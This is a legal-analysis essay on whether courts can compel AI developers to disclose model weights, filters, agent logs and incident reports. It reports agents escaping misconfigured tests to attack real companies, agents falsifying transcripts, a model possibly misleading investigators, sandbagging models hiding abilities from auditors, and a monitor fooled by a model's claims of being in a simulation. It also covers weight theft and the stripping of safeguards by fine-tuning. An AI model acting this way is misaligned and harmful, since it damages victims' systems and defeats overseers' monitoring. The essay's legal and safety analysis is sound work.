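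The trial judge in *Jean* also relied on the law enforcement privilege, which lets the government withhold investigative methods when the public interest in secrecy outweighs the defendant's need. Jean had proposed a protective order, but the judge thought the risk of an accidental leak was too great. He added that "mere knowledge" of the flaw might allow the defense's expert to build an exploit or help others do so. The appeals court found no clear error.

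An AI developer could make much the same argument about a gap in its misuse filters. The Federal Circuit rejected a similar fear in Micron's case, but those pages described how to make memory chips, while the secret in *Jean* could have helped somebody break into other people's computers. *Jean* is still an imperfect comparison, because Jean had shown so little need for the code that even a modest danger would have outweighed it. The law enforcement privilege also protects the government's methods, not a developer's, so a developer would have to rely on the ordinary discovery rules.

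In *United States v. Gonzales*, a 2019 Arizona case about a different police program, the court found the program material to the defense but refused to give the defendant a copy because an FBI agent had testified that doing so would severely hamper investigations. Supervised testing would not have created the same risk.

### Why a criminal defendant has a stronger claim

A criminal defendant can go to prison, and the Constitution guarantees them a fair trial, including the right to confront witnesses and obtain evidence. A civil party's right to discovery comes mostly from the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Due process also entitles civil parties to a fair hearing, but not normally to every piece of evidence that might help them.

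The government also chooses to bring a criminal case, and it can't imprison someone while withholding evidence that might help the defense. In *Jencks v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that the government must drop a prosecution if it refuses to obey an order to produce its informants' reports. *Network investigative source code and due process* (Owsley, 2017) argues that the outcome in *Michaud* follows from this precedent.

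Apple, like the prosecutors, had started its case and could protect its secrets by dropping it. An AI developer that is being sued can't drop the case, so it can only settle, give up a defense or accept defeat.

Excluding the secret evidence would also have a different effect in a civil case. Exclusion hurt the prosecutors because they had to prove Michaud's guilt. In most suits against an AI developer, the plaintiff has to prove the case, so excluding the evidence may help the developer. Sanctions under Rule 37 also fit poorly, because they punish disobedience, and a developer that withholds material with the judge's permission has not disobeyed. The judge could instead let the developer withhold the material only if it conceded the point at issue, a condition Ray could have set for OpenAI.

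### How the US government can enter a private lawsuit

The state secrets privilege lets the US government keep evidence out of a civil case when disclosure would endanger national security. If the government is not a party, it can ask to intervene in the suit and claim the privilege.

The Supreme Court set out the procedure for claiming the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber had crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Court said that the head of the department in control of the matter must personally consider it and make a formal claim. A private company can't claim or waive the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military secrets. The more the other side needs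 the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim. But if the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege applies however much the other side needs the evidence.

The trial judge in *Reynolds* had treated the government's negligence as proved because it would not show him the report, much as Hamilton later treated a disputed fact as proved against NSO. The Supreme Court reversed, accepting the government's secrecy claim without reading the report. It said that a judge should not insist on reading a document privately if the danger of disclosing it is already clear. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance of the plane and revealed little about the secret equipment. The families failed to get the case reopened, but the report's contents are a good reason for judges to examine secrecy claims carefully.

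The effect on a lawsuit depends on how much of it relies on the secret. Often the privileged evidence simply drops out and the case continues. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), the privilege ended the case. Five men had sued a flight-planning company, alleging that it helped the CIA fly them to places where interrogators tortured them. The government intervened before the company had even answered the complaint. By six votes to five, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It explained that a case must end if:

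- the plaintiffs can't prove their claims without the secret
- the defendant can't present a valid defense without it
- going ahead would create an unacceptable risk of exposing it

The court relied on the last of these, although much about the CIA program was already public.

In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Navy had canceled a contract for a stealth aircraft, saying that the contractors had defaulted. The contractors replied that the government had caused the delays by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. Discovery on this defense led to unauthorized disclosures of military secrets, and the government claimed the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court decided that if nobody could safely litigate the contractors' defense, the government could not enforce its own claim either, and it left both sides where they had been when the lawsuit began. The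 Court based this on its power over government contracts, so the ruling would matter to an AI developer mainly in a dispute with a government customer.

The privilege can cover technology that a private company invented. In *Crater Corp. v. Lucent Technologies* (2005), Crater, a small company, accused Lucent of misusing its design for an underwater fiber-optic connector. The government intervened and claimed the privilege over material on the device. The Federal Circuit upheld the privilege but revived the trade secret part of the suit. The trial judge had dismissed that part without determining which secrets were in dispute and whether the withheld evidence was relevant to them.

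A foreign government has much less power than the US government to block disclosure in a US court. Hamilton weighed Israel's interests as only one of several factors, and she penalized NSO for withholding the evidence. If the US government had validly claimed the state secrets privilege over the Pegasus code, she could not have ordered NSO to produce it or penalized NSO for keeping it secret.

### What the government could protect in an AI case

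The US government now has a clear interest in some of the AI developers' secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to them and did not publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

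The statement did not announce a pause in the research, but Reuters, citing two anonymous sources, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused it at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, published in The Jerusalem Post). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

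A request to stop research would not excuse a developer from discovery, because it is not a claim of privilege. An official such as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would have to formally claim the privilege in the lawsuit and explain the danger to the judge. No public record appears to show that the government has asserted the state secrets privilege over a commercial AI model, although it could have discussed doing so with a developer in private.

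The government's strongest claim of privilege would cover methods for attacking encryption that is still in use. It could probably also protect what the NSA told the companies about those methods. In an ordinary lawsuit, safety test reports are a more likely source of conflict. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". A plaintiff who asked for every test a developer ran before release might therefore also be asking for records of the government's review.

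The government would have a much weaker claim over most of what plaintiffs have requested so far. A teenager's conversations with ChatGPT, a memo about shortening safety tests and a dataset of pirated books aren't military secrets, even if the same company studies cryptography. If a report covered both self-harm and code-breaking, the judge could remove the pages on code-breaking and order the company to disclose the rest. The government might object that even the remaining pages contained clues to the secret material. That argument succeeded in *Jeppesen*, but it would be hard to make about self-harm tests.

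A state secrets claim over a whole model would be more plausible if the model had found the weaknesses itself and could find them again. The judge would still need evidence about that particular model. If the public already uses the model, the government would have to explain what secret the weights could reveal that users can't get from the product. It might answer that the product's filters block requests for new attacks, and that anyone with the weights could remove those filters.

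The danger may also shrink with time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to encryption without these weaknesses by mid-2027. Once most other organizations have done the same, a judge would have more reason to question a claim of secrecy over the old attacks, though those attacks could still expose previously recorded messages. Bryan deferred to the classification in *Tippens*, but a later judge would not have to, because the test under *Reynolds* is whether disclosure would be dangerous, and classification alone does not establish that.

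The government could also make disclosure harder without claiming the privilege. Reuters reports that the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and to demand a first look at important findings. It is unclear whether these would be formal rules. If they were, and they extended to litigation, an expert might need a clearance before inspecting the relevant records, and the government would decide who got one.

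## How model weights differ from source code as evidence and as a hazard

Most of the disputes so far concerned source code, which experts can read and learn from. They would learn almost nothing from reading a model's weights, because the weights are only useful when somebody runs them. That also makes a stolen copy of the weights more dangerous than most stolen code.

### What a copy gives its holder

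A programmer can read source code to learn what a program does, as Barr's team did with Toyota's throttle control. But someone who steals the code still has to build the program, supply any data it needs and set it up on suitable machines. An AI developer's training code only describes how to make a model, so a thief would also need the training data and a great deal of computing power. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, estimates that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering.

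The weights are the result of that spending. They are long tables of numbers without labels or comments, and nobody can normally point to the number that produced a particular answer. A thief mainly needs the right hardware to run them. A very large model won't fit on a laptop, but a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could rent or buy a big enough server. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing such thefts, notes that a competitor could then offer the model to customers at "negligible marginal cost".

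The thief would also avoid the developer's safeguards. Filters that run as separate programs would stay on the developer's servers. Other safeguards, such as trained refusals of dangerous requests, are part of the weights, but the thief could remove them by fine-tuning the model.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how well such built-in safeguards resist attack. They used eight methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from a small Llama 3 model. The method with the best overall score cut the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 70 percent to 26 percent, about the same as guessing. The best of five attacks that only changed the prompt raised accuracy to 28 percent, while the best of six attacks that changed the model's internals raised it to 66 percent. Fine-tuning could undo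 even the leading methods within 16 training steps. One method held accuracy to 36 percent, but it made the model's writing much less fluent.

A frontier developer may have better methods than these. Still, a judge shouldn't assume that a model's refusals would survive a theft.

### How long a theft would take

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Transferring it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours, or about 4.4 hours at two bytes per parameter. The file could be smaller, because Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could shrink a model at least sixteenfold with little loss of quality, though they tested this fully only on small models.

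Because model weights are so large, developers can defend them by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including such limits. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends building the limits into hardware, so that they hold even if nobody notices the theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if a data center lets only 10 gigabytes out, a thief can't take more than that. To make a terabyte take a year, a developer would have to limit outgoing data to about 250,000 bits per second, one four-thousandth of the speed in the example above, which would be hard to do on a system that serves millions of customers.

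A court order to hand over a copy would bypass these limits, because a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a phone. The copy would then be protected only by the recipient's security.

In 2024 RAND, a US research organization, proposed a five-level scale for judging how well a developer protects its weights. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a system at level 3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, level 4 can stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 might stop most of their top-priority operations. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or below, according to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both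 companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers.

These assessments give only weak support to a plaintiff who argues that the weights are already at risk, so one more copy would add little. A second copy gives thieves a second place to attack, and few law firms or expert consultancies are likely to have better security than OpenAI. But the assessments do weaken any developer's claim that its own building is perfectly safe. The useful comparison for a judge is between the security of the proposed inspection site and the weights' current security.

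Weights are easier to protect than code in one respect, because an expert who reads training code might remember a clever method, but nobody can memorize a trillion numbers. If an expert only runs tests on the developer's machines and can't copy the files, the weights could be safer than code would be in an ordinary guarded inspection. RAND also found that developers' algorithmic insights, meaning their knowledge of how to build better models, are harder to protect than weights because they are spread more widely.

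Rivals can also copy some of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI have accused Chinese AI companies of distilling US frontier models (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation therefore reduces the harm that stolen weights would add, but probably not by much, because, as Brown and colleagues note, distilled models usually perform much worse than the original.

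### Why nobody can take a leak back

A company can change a leaked password or patch a flaw that leaked code reveals, but a developer can't update, switch off or monitor stolen weights once they are running on somebody else's computer. A court could order a known thief to delete the files, as Hamilton ordered NSO to destroy its WhatsApp code, but that wouldn't remove copies the thief had already passed on.

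Brown and colleagues recommend hiding a watermark in the weights so that investigators can trace a stolen copy. If a court ordered several copies, the developer could mark each one differently. The marks would show whose copy had leaked and might make recipients more careful, but they would not undo a leak.

The harm from a leak may shrink as newer models overtake the leaked one and defenders fix the weaknesses it can exploit. But if the model can find new attacks on computer systems, the worst damage could come in the first few weeks.

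### Stolen capabilities and evaded filters

Disclosing a developer's filters and monitoring rules creates a different danger from disclosing its weights. Someone who learns how a filter works still has to use the developer's product, so the developer can watch for attempts to evade the filter, ban the account and change the filter. Apple's concern about its detection methods was similar to this concern about filters.

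Filters are easier to leak than model weights, though the damage from a leak is also easier to repair. The important part of a filter might be a threshold or a list of phrases short enough to fit in one paragraph of an expert report, so a limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop it from leaking. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers who can examine a developer's filters may learn the filters' weak points, which could help attackers if leaked.

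The two dangers overlap because a thief who has the weights can experiment on them without the developer noticing, then try the most successful prompts on the public product. Attacks developed on one model often work on another. Casper, Ezell and colleagues report in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from experiments on openly available models.

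This distinction affects the precautions a judge orders. The priority with weights is to prevent copying, so a judge can let an expert learn a good deal from supervised tests. Knowledge of the filters is itself dangerous, so an order about them also has to cover notes, reports and testimony.

### What each kind of access can prove

An expert can examine a model in several ways without receiving a copy of its weights. One is to study its activations, the temporary numbers the model computes while it answers a message. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the activations change with every word.

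| Access | What it can help prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the deployed system | How the product behaves now | The product may have changed since the disputed event |
| Queries with safeguards off | How much difference the safeguards made | The expert may receive dangerous answers |
| Internal activations | Whether the model registered something, such as a user's age | The methods can raise false alarms |
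| Fine-tuning | Whether the model had an ability that its training had only hidden | The new training may add abilities of its own |
| Documents | What the developer's staff knew and decided | The documents may be wrong or incomplete |

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every possible input, so the testers' choice of questions shapes what they find. Queries can reveal a fault but can't prove there are none. Testers also can't separate the model from its filters, because a refusal looks the same to the user whether it came from the model or from a separate program.

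Their best example is a model that might tell users what they want to hear. An auditor could question it while posing as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers, but other questions might produce a different result. Showing that the model's activations contain no trace of the user's politics would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't adjust its answers to suit those politics.

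In an injury case, an expert might use a similar test to find out whether a chatbot had registered that a user was a child. A positive result would suggest that a better-designed product could have acted on that information, but it wouldn't show that anyone at the company knew the user was a child.

Casper and colleagues proposed letting auditors run any test they liked without taking the weights away, through an interface on the developer's servers that prevented copying. Auditors could develop the tests on a mock version of the model, then submit them to run on the real one. The researchers argued that technical, physical and legal precautions could reduce the risk of a leak to the level of common existing practices. This seems plausible, but they didn't test it. Even limited access can also reveal something about a model. Charnock and colleagues point out that the probabilities a model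 assigns to possible next words can help an outsider work out its size and design.

Access to a model with its safeguards off needs particular care. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were intentionally run without their cyber safeguards, and that a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had given them internet access. A court's expert could make the same mistake, but keeping the test computer offline, as courts already do for source code, would prevent it.

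### Newer evidence on whether queries are enough

The experiments by Che and colleagues support the 2024 argument. A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the best-scoring method had removed the dangerous knowledge, while one who could change the model's internals would have found that most of it was still there. In a lawsuit, the tester's level of access could therefore affect whether a court accepts a developer's claim to have removed a capability. But if the injured person used only the public product, a fault that appears only after retraining may have little to do with the injury.

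*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that deeper access doesn't guarantee a correct judgment about a model. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their full abilities during tests, and a second team had to identify which ones. The second team could question the models and study their activations for up to 160 person-hours, but it judged only one of the five correctly. It then got up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. It found a deceptive model it had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly. Training had also improved some of the honest models, which made them look as if they had been hiding abilities.

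The first team was trying to fool the second, so the second team's task was harder than examining a product whose developer had made an honest mistake. Five models are also too few to estimate an error rate reliably. Even so, the result suggests that an expert who tells a jury that a model was concealing an ability should have to show how often the same method wrongly flags an ordinary model.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time about the hidden behavior. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of investigations. The three best tools, which used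 a second AI model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. Tools that examined or altered activations did worse than these three, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent.

This is good evidence that a skillful questioner can learn more than somebody with deep access and poor tools, but it doesn't show that access to the public product is enough. The best tools could make the model continue a text outside the normal chat format, or start its answer with words the investigator chose, which many products don't allow. Their advantage also largely disappeared on the models that were hardest to investigate. The agent often failed to make good use of the internal tools' output, and a human specialist might have done better. The agent also wasn't allowed to fine-tune the models, which was the method that worked best for Che and colleagues.

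These studies all concern the search for unknown faults, whereas a plaintiff usually knows what went wrong and wants to show why, so queries are more useful in court than in an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least query access, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system being examined. A plaintiff whose son received harmful answers can start by sending the same messages to the same system. If the dispute is over whether a filter was too weak, the expert can repeat the test with the filter off. Only a narrower question, such as whether the developer had really removed a dangerous ability, would justify access to activations or fine-tuning.

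### Why weights may not reproduce a disputed answer

If a plaintiff obtained the weights and typed in the injured person's last message, the answer could still differ from the original. The developer's system prompt might have contained instructions that changed the original response. The product might have added earlier messages, saved memories or web search results. A filter might have blocked one draft or let another through.

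The same weights can be sold as two products. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5's filters block more. Anthropic released Fable 5 generally and kept Mythos 5 for invited users. Safeguards can also differ between users of the same model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors used Anthropic's models without protections that other users had. An expert who had only the weights could not tell which version a person had used.

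Chance also affects a language model's answers. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. The developer's sampling settings control how often the software picks a less likely one. Even with the randomness turned off, small differences in how machines round numbers can occasionally change an answer.

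An expert therefore needs enough attempts to catch a rare answer. If a harmful answer appears in 1 percent of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63 percent for 100 attempts. It takes 299 attempts to reach 95 percent. If a developer repeats a conversation ten times and gets ten safe answers, that is weak evidence that the model is safe, because a model with this 1 percent rate would give the same result about 90 percent of the time.

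A plaintiff has little reason to ask a court for the weights of an openly released model, such as Llama, because they are already public. But if a company fine-tuned the model before putting it in its product, or added its own prompt and filters, the plaintiff still needs the modified version, or at least a record of the changes.

### Preserving the exact version

Developers replace models often and may change a system prompt or a filter without giving the product a new name. By the time a family finds a transcript and hires a lawyer, the system that produced it may no longer exist. Charnock and colleagues say that outside testers need access to the same version, even after an update replaces it, so that others can repeat their results.

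For a lawsuit, the developer would have to preserve:

- the weights and the code that ran them
- the system prompt, sampling settings and any saved memories
- the filters, including their thresholds on the relevant dates
- the tools the model could use, and what they returned in the disputed conversation

A developer can keep its own search tool, but it can't preserve the whole web as it was when the model searched it, so the expert may have to feed the recorded search results back to the model.

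Storing all this costs less than keeping an old model available to customers, because a terabyte of storage costs very little and the developer would need to load the model onto a server only when the experts were ready to test it. The archive would need the same protection as the developer's current models, since a retired model can still be dangerous.

The plaintiff also has to know that the developer preserved the right model. The developer can calculate a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer recorded the hashes when it released the model, and its logs show which version answered each message, a neutral expert can check the match without seeing the weights. A hash calculated after the lawsuit began would show only that nobody had changed the file since the hash was calculated.

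Federal Rule 37(e) gives developers a reason to preserve evidence early. If a company should have expected a lawsuit but lost electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the evidence can't be restored or replaced, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to the company, or even end the case. The rule probably covers deleted models as well as deleted emails, though a judge might not expect a developer to keep every minor version forever. A plaintiff's lawyer can make the duty clearer by promptly sending the developer the dates of the disputed conversations and asking it to keep everything that produced them.

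## Applying the cases to a request for a frontier model's weights

No known ruling decides whether a developer must hand over the secret weights of a frontier model. A judge who received such a request would have to reason from disputes over other secrets, and the outcomes of those disputes varied widely.

| Case | Secret | Holder's role | Objection | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WhatsApp v. NSO* | NSO's Pegasus code | Defendant | Foreign law, relevance | Viewing in Israel, by Israelis only | Court treated a disputed fact as proved |
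| *Apple v. NSO* | Apple's detection methods | Plaintiff | A leak would help spyware makers | None | Apple withdrew its suit |
| WhatsApp's contempt motion | WhatsApp's detection markers | Plaintiff | Disclosure would help spyware makers | A general written description | WhatsApp failed to prove a violation |
| *X v. Apple and OpenAI* | OpenAI's source code | Defendant | Irrelevant, other sources available | API documents instead | Judge refused the request |
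| Publishers' suits against OpenAI | Training data and user conversations | Defendant | Burden, user privacy | Guarded inspection, de-identified samples | Judge ordered access |
| Yangtze's suit against Micron | Micron's manufacturing documents | Defendant | Past theft, national security | Printed pages for outside lawyers | Judge ordered all 73 pages |
| *Bookout v. Toyota* | Toyota's throttle code | Defendant | None, because Toyota agreed to a review | Guarded inspection | Jury found for the plaintiffs |
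| *United States v. Michaud* | The FBI's hacking tool | Prosecutor | Secrecy of the FBI's methods | Private hearing with the judge | Judge excluded evidence and prosecutors dropped the case |

Most of the parties who got access were suing over the thing they asked to see. WhatsApp blamed Pegasus for the attack on its users, and Bookout blamed the throttle software for her crash. X, by contrast, wanted OpenAI's code only to answer a possible defense about the iPhone, and Ray thought X could look for that answer elsewhere.

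The consequences of withholding information depended on the holder's role in the case. Hamilton could penalize NSO because it was a defendant disobeying an order. She did not need to penalize WhatsApp in 2026, because a party that withholds the evidence for its own claims fails to prove them. Apple avoided that outcome by dropping its claims.

### How close the NSO and Apple cases come

If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the model is the alleged instrument of harm, as Pegasus was, so the developer would struggle to argue that the model's behavior is irrelevant. To that extent, *WhatsApp v. NSO* is a good analogy, and it supports an order for information about how the agent worked.

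WhatsApp v. NSO is a much weaker argument for handing over the weights. An expert could have read the Pegasus code to learn how the spyware extracted data, but would learn almost nothing from reading weights. The nearest equivalent to the Pegasus code in an AI case is the agent's log, together with the instructions and tools the developer gave the agent. Judge Hamilton also never ruled on whether a leak of Pegasus would endanger the public, and the danger of a leak would be the main objection to releasing weights.

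Apple's case is closer to a dispute over an AI developer's monitoring rules. Apple's threat intelligence and a developer's monitoring rules both work better when attackers don't know the details, and both protect people outside the lawsuit. But Apple was the plaintiff, so it could drop its suit, an option a defendant doesn't have. Apple (2024) told the court that it would instead use its security staff and threat intelligence to stop spyware "through technical methods".

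Apple's detection methods were also not the subject of its claims. In a suit over an AI intrusion, the plaintiff may allege that missing or weak safeguards caused the damage. Apple's experience is therefore a reason to handle information about such safeguards carefully, but it doesn't justify letting a defendant withhold that information without consequence. The analogy would be much stronger if the developer were the plaintiff, for example in a suit against a customer for misuse.

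### The 2026 intrusions and the first lawsuit

By September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident like the three from July, in which Claude models got into real systems during misconfigured security tests. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to find hidden information on a fictional target's computers. Their prompts said they had no internet access and did not list the systems they could attack. Irregular, an outside company that Anthropic identified in July, built all four tests.

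The incident most likely to produce a conventional lawsuit involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target in an exercise shared its name with a real company, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. The damage included deleted records and bulk downloads of user data. In its written reasoning, the model correctly described the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.

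In a larger incident in July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

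*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants an injunction and no damages, and that Hugging Face is not a party. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said the group went ahead because the company was not acting. LASST has to show an injury of its own, and relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the attack. If the court decides this is not enough, the suit could end before anyone argues about OpenAI's internals. There appears to be no ruling yet.

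The suit relies on a California law in force since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes its main provision, which bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This removes one reason for examining a model, because the plaintiff no longer has to rebut the claim that the AI acted alone. The law doesn't establish that the developer was careless or knew what its agents were doing. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

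LASST's complaint also suggests that the best evidence would be in emails and meeting notes. It alleges that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on July 5 and resumed the tests two days later. Unlike the model's weights, those records might show what the staff knew when they restarted the tests.

### A hypothetical suit by the company that was attacked

The following lawsuit is hypothetical, though its facts resemble the Opus 4.7 incident. A developer hires an outside firm to test a new model's hacking ability with its cyber safeguards switched off. Somebody leaves the test network connected to the internet, and the model enters a real company's systems, copies some customer records and deletes others.

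The company sues the developer in a federal court in California, for negligence and under the state's computer-access law. It asks for the weights, the agent's logs, the monitoring rules and all incident reports. The developer admits its agent entered the systems, but it blames the testing firm for the open connection, says it could not have foreseen the attack, and disputes how much data the agent took. A judge should consider the four items separately, because they bear on different disputes and would do different kinds of damage if they leaked.

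### The agent's logs

The company should get the complete logs of every run that reached its systems. They record the agent's commands and written reasoning, so they could show what the agent took and deleted, and when it encountered signs that the target was real.

The company would have some evidence of its own. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed roughly 17,600 automated actions in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But an agent can damage a victim's records, and those records never contain the agent's reasoning or the developer's instructions to it.

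A summary by the developer would be a poor substitute. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the reasoning was biased toward that explanation despite considerable evidence against it. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from Claude's writing alone. A plaintiff with only the July account would have had a much weaker case.

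The developer's search for relevant logs can fail too. Anthropic's first review, of about 141,000 runs, missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. It found them in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The judge could require the hypothetical developer to explain how it searched, and let the company's expert propose more search terms.

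The logs may contain working attack methods, passwords and other victims' data. But such logs are not always too dangerous to show, since Anthropic published the transcript of its most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Outside lawyers and experts could read the full logs on an offline computer, while the company's staff could see only the parts about its systems. Court filings could leave out the attack steps. Corley made the same arrangement for the weapons advice in the Tumbler Ridge conversations.

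An expert would also have to check that the logs are genuine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed from the Hugging Face attack. The falsified commands it found were small experiments and were easy to spot. In the hypothetical case, the expert could compare the logs with the company's own server records.

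Reading the logs may require help from AI. Anthropic's seven runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a small team could probably review them. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. Sol made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. It had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. A court's expert should use a model from another source, running on the inspection computer.

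If the developer refused to produce the logs, the judge could treat the company's account of the stolen and deleted data as proved. That sanction would fit the refusal, because the logs are the best evidence on that dispute. The developer should not be able to avoid the sanction by producing heavily redacted logs, because under Rule 37(a)(4) an evasive or incomplete response to a discovery request counts as a failure to respond. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas quoted that rule in the X case.

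### Incident reports

The incident reports could show whether the developer should have expected the attack. Anthropic says it had seen milder forms of its models' reckless behavior and had described them in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It also says its pre-release tests gave no warning of a problem this serious. A plaintiff would quote the first statement and a developer the second, and internal reports from before the test would help a jury decide between them.

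A request for all incident reports would be too broad. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behavior by AI agents, most of which would have nothing to do with this company. The judge could limit the order to reports on this intrusion and on earlier escapes from tests that involved the same model, its predecessor or the same testing firm. The developer would also have to produce any warnings its staff gave about running the test without safeguards.

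The testing firm is another source. It would probably have the network settings, its contract with the developer and their messages about who had to keep the test offline. The company could obtain these with a subpoena, a formal demand that can be sent to people outside the lawsuit. The firm might try to protect itself or an important customer, so its records should supplement the developer's, not replace them.

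The company could also use the developer's public statements as evidence. TechSpot, for example, quotes Anthropic as saying that its incidents reflected a "failure of operational security". If the hypothetical developer had said something similar, it might stipulate that the test network should have been offline, which would save both sides a long argument about the settings. The company would still need the earlier reports to show that the developer could have foreseen what the agent would do once online.

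These reports are mostly safe to disclose to outside lawyers. A few pages might describe unfixed flaws or name other victims, and the developer could black those out. It might also argue that some reports are privileged because its lawyers had them prepared for the lawsuit. Privilege can protect a report but not the underlying facts, so the company could still ask what the developer's staff knew.

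If the developer withheld the earlier reports after being ordered to produce them, the judge could treat it as proved that the developer knew its model might attack systems outside the test.

### Monitoring rules

The company has less need for the monitoring rules. The developer switched off its cyber safeguards for the test, so their exact thresholds can't explain why the agent wasn't stopped. The relevant facts are who decided to turn the safeguards off, what other monitoring was running, and whether the disabled safeguards would have worked.

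The developer can answer the last of these questions without revealing the rules. Anthropic tested several of its safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyber filters for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters that stop dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. A newer monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted as true the model's written claims of being in a simulation.

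That last result also shows why the details need protection. An attacker who knew exactly which statements persuaded the monitor could try to make an agent write them. The full rules and failed test cases would help an attacker much more than the general public description does.

A neutral expert could run the logs through the safeguards that were in place on the day of the intrusion and report whether each one would have stopped the agent. The company would see the results and could question the expert, but would not see the safeguards' rules. If the developer argued that its filters could never have caught this kind of attack, the company would have a better reason to have its own expert inspect them.

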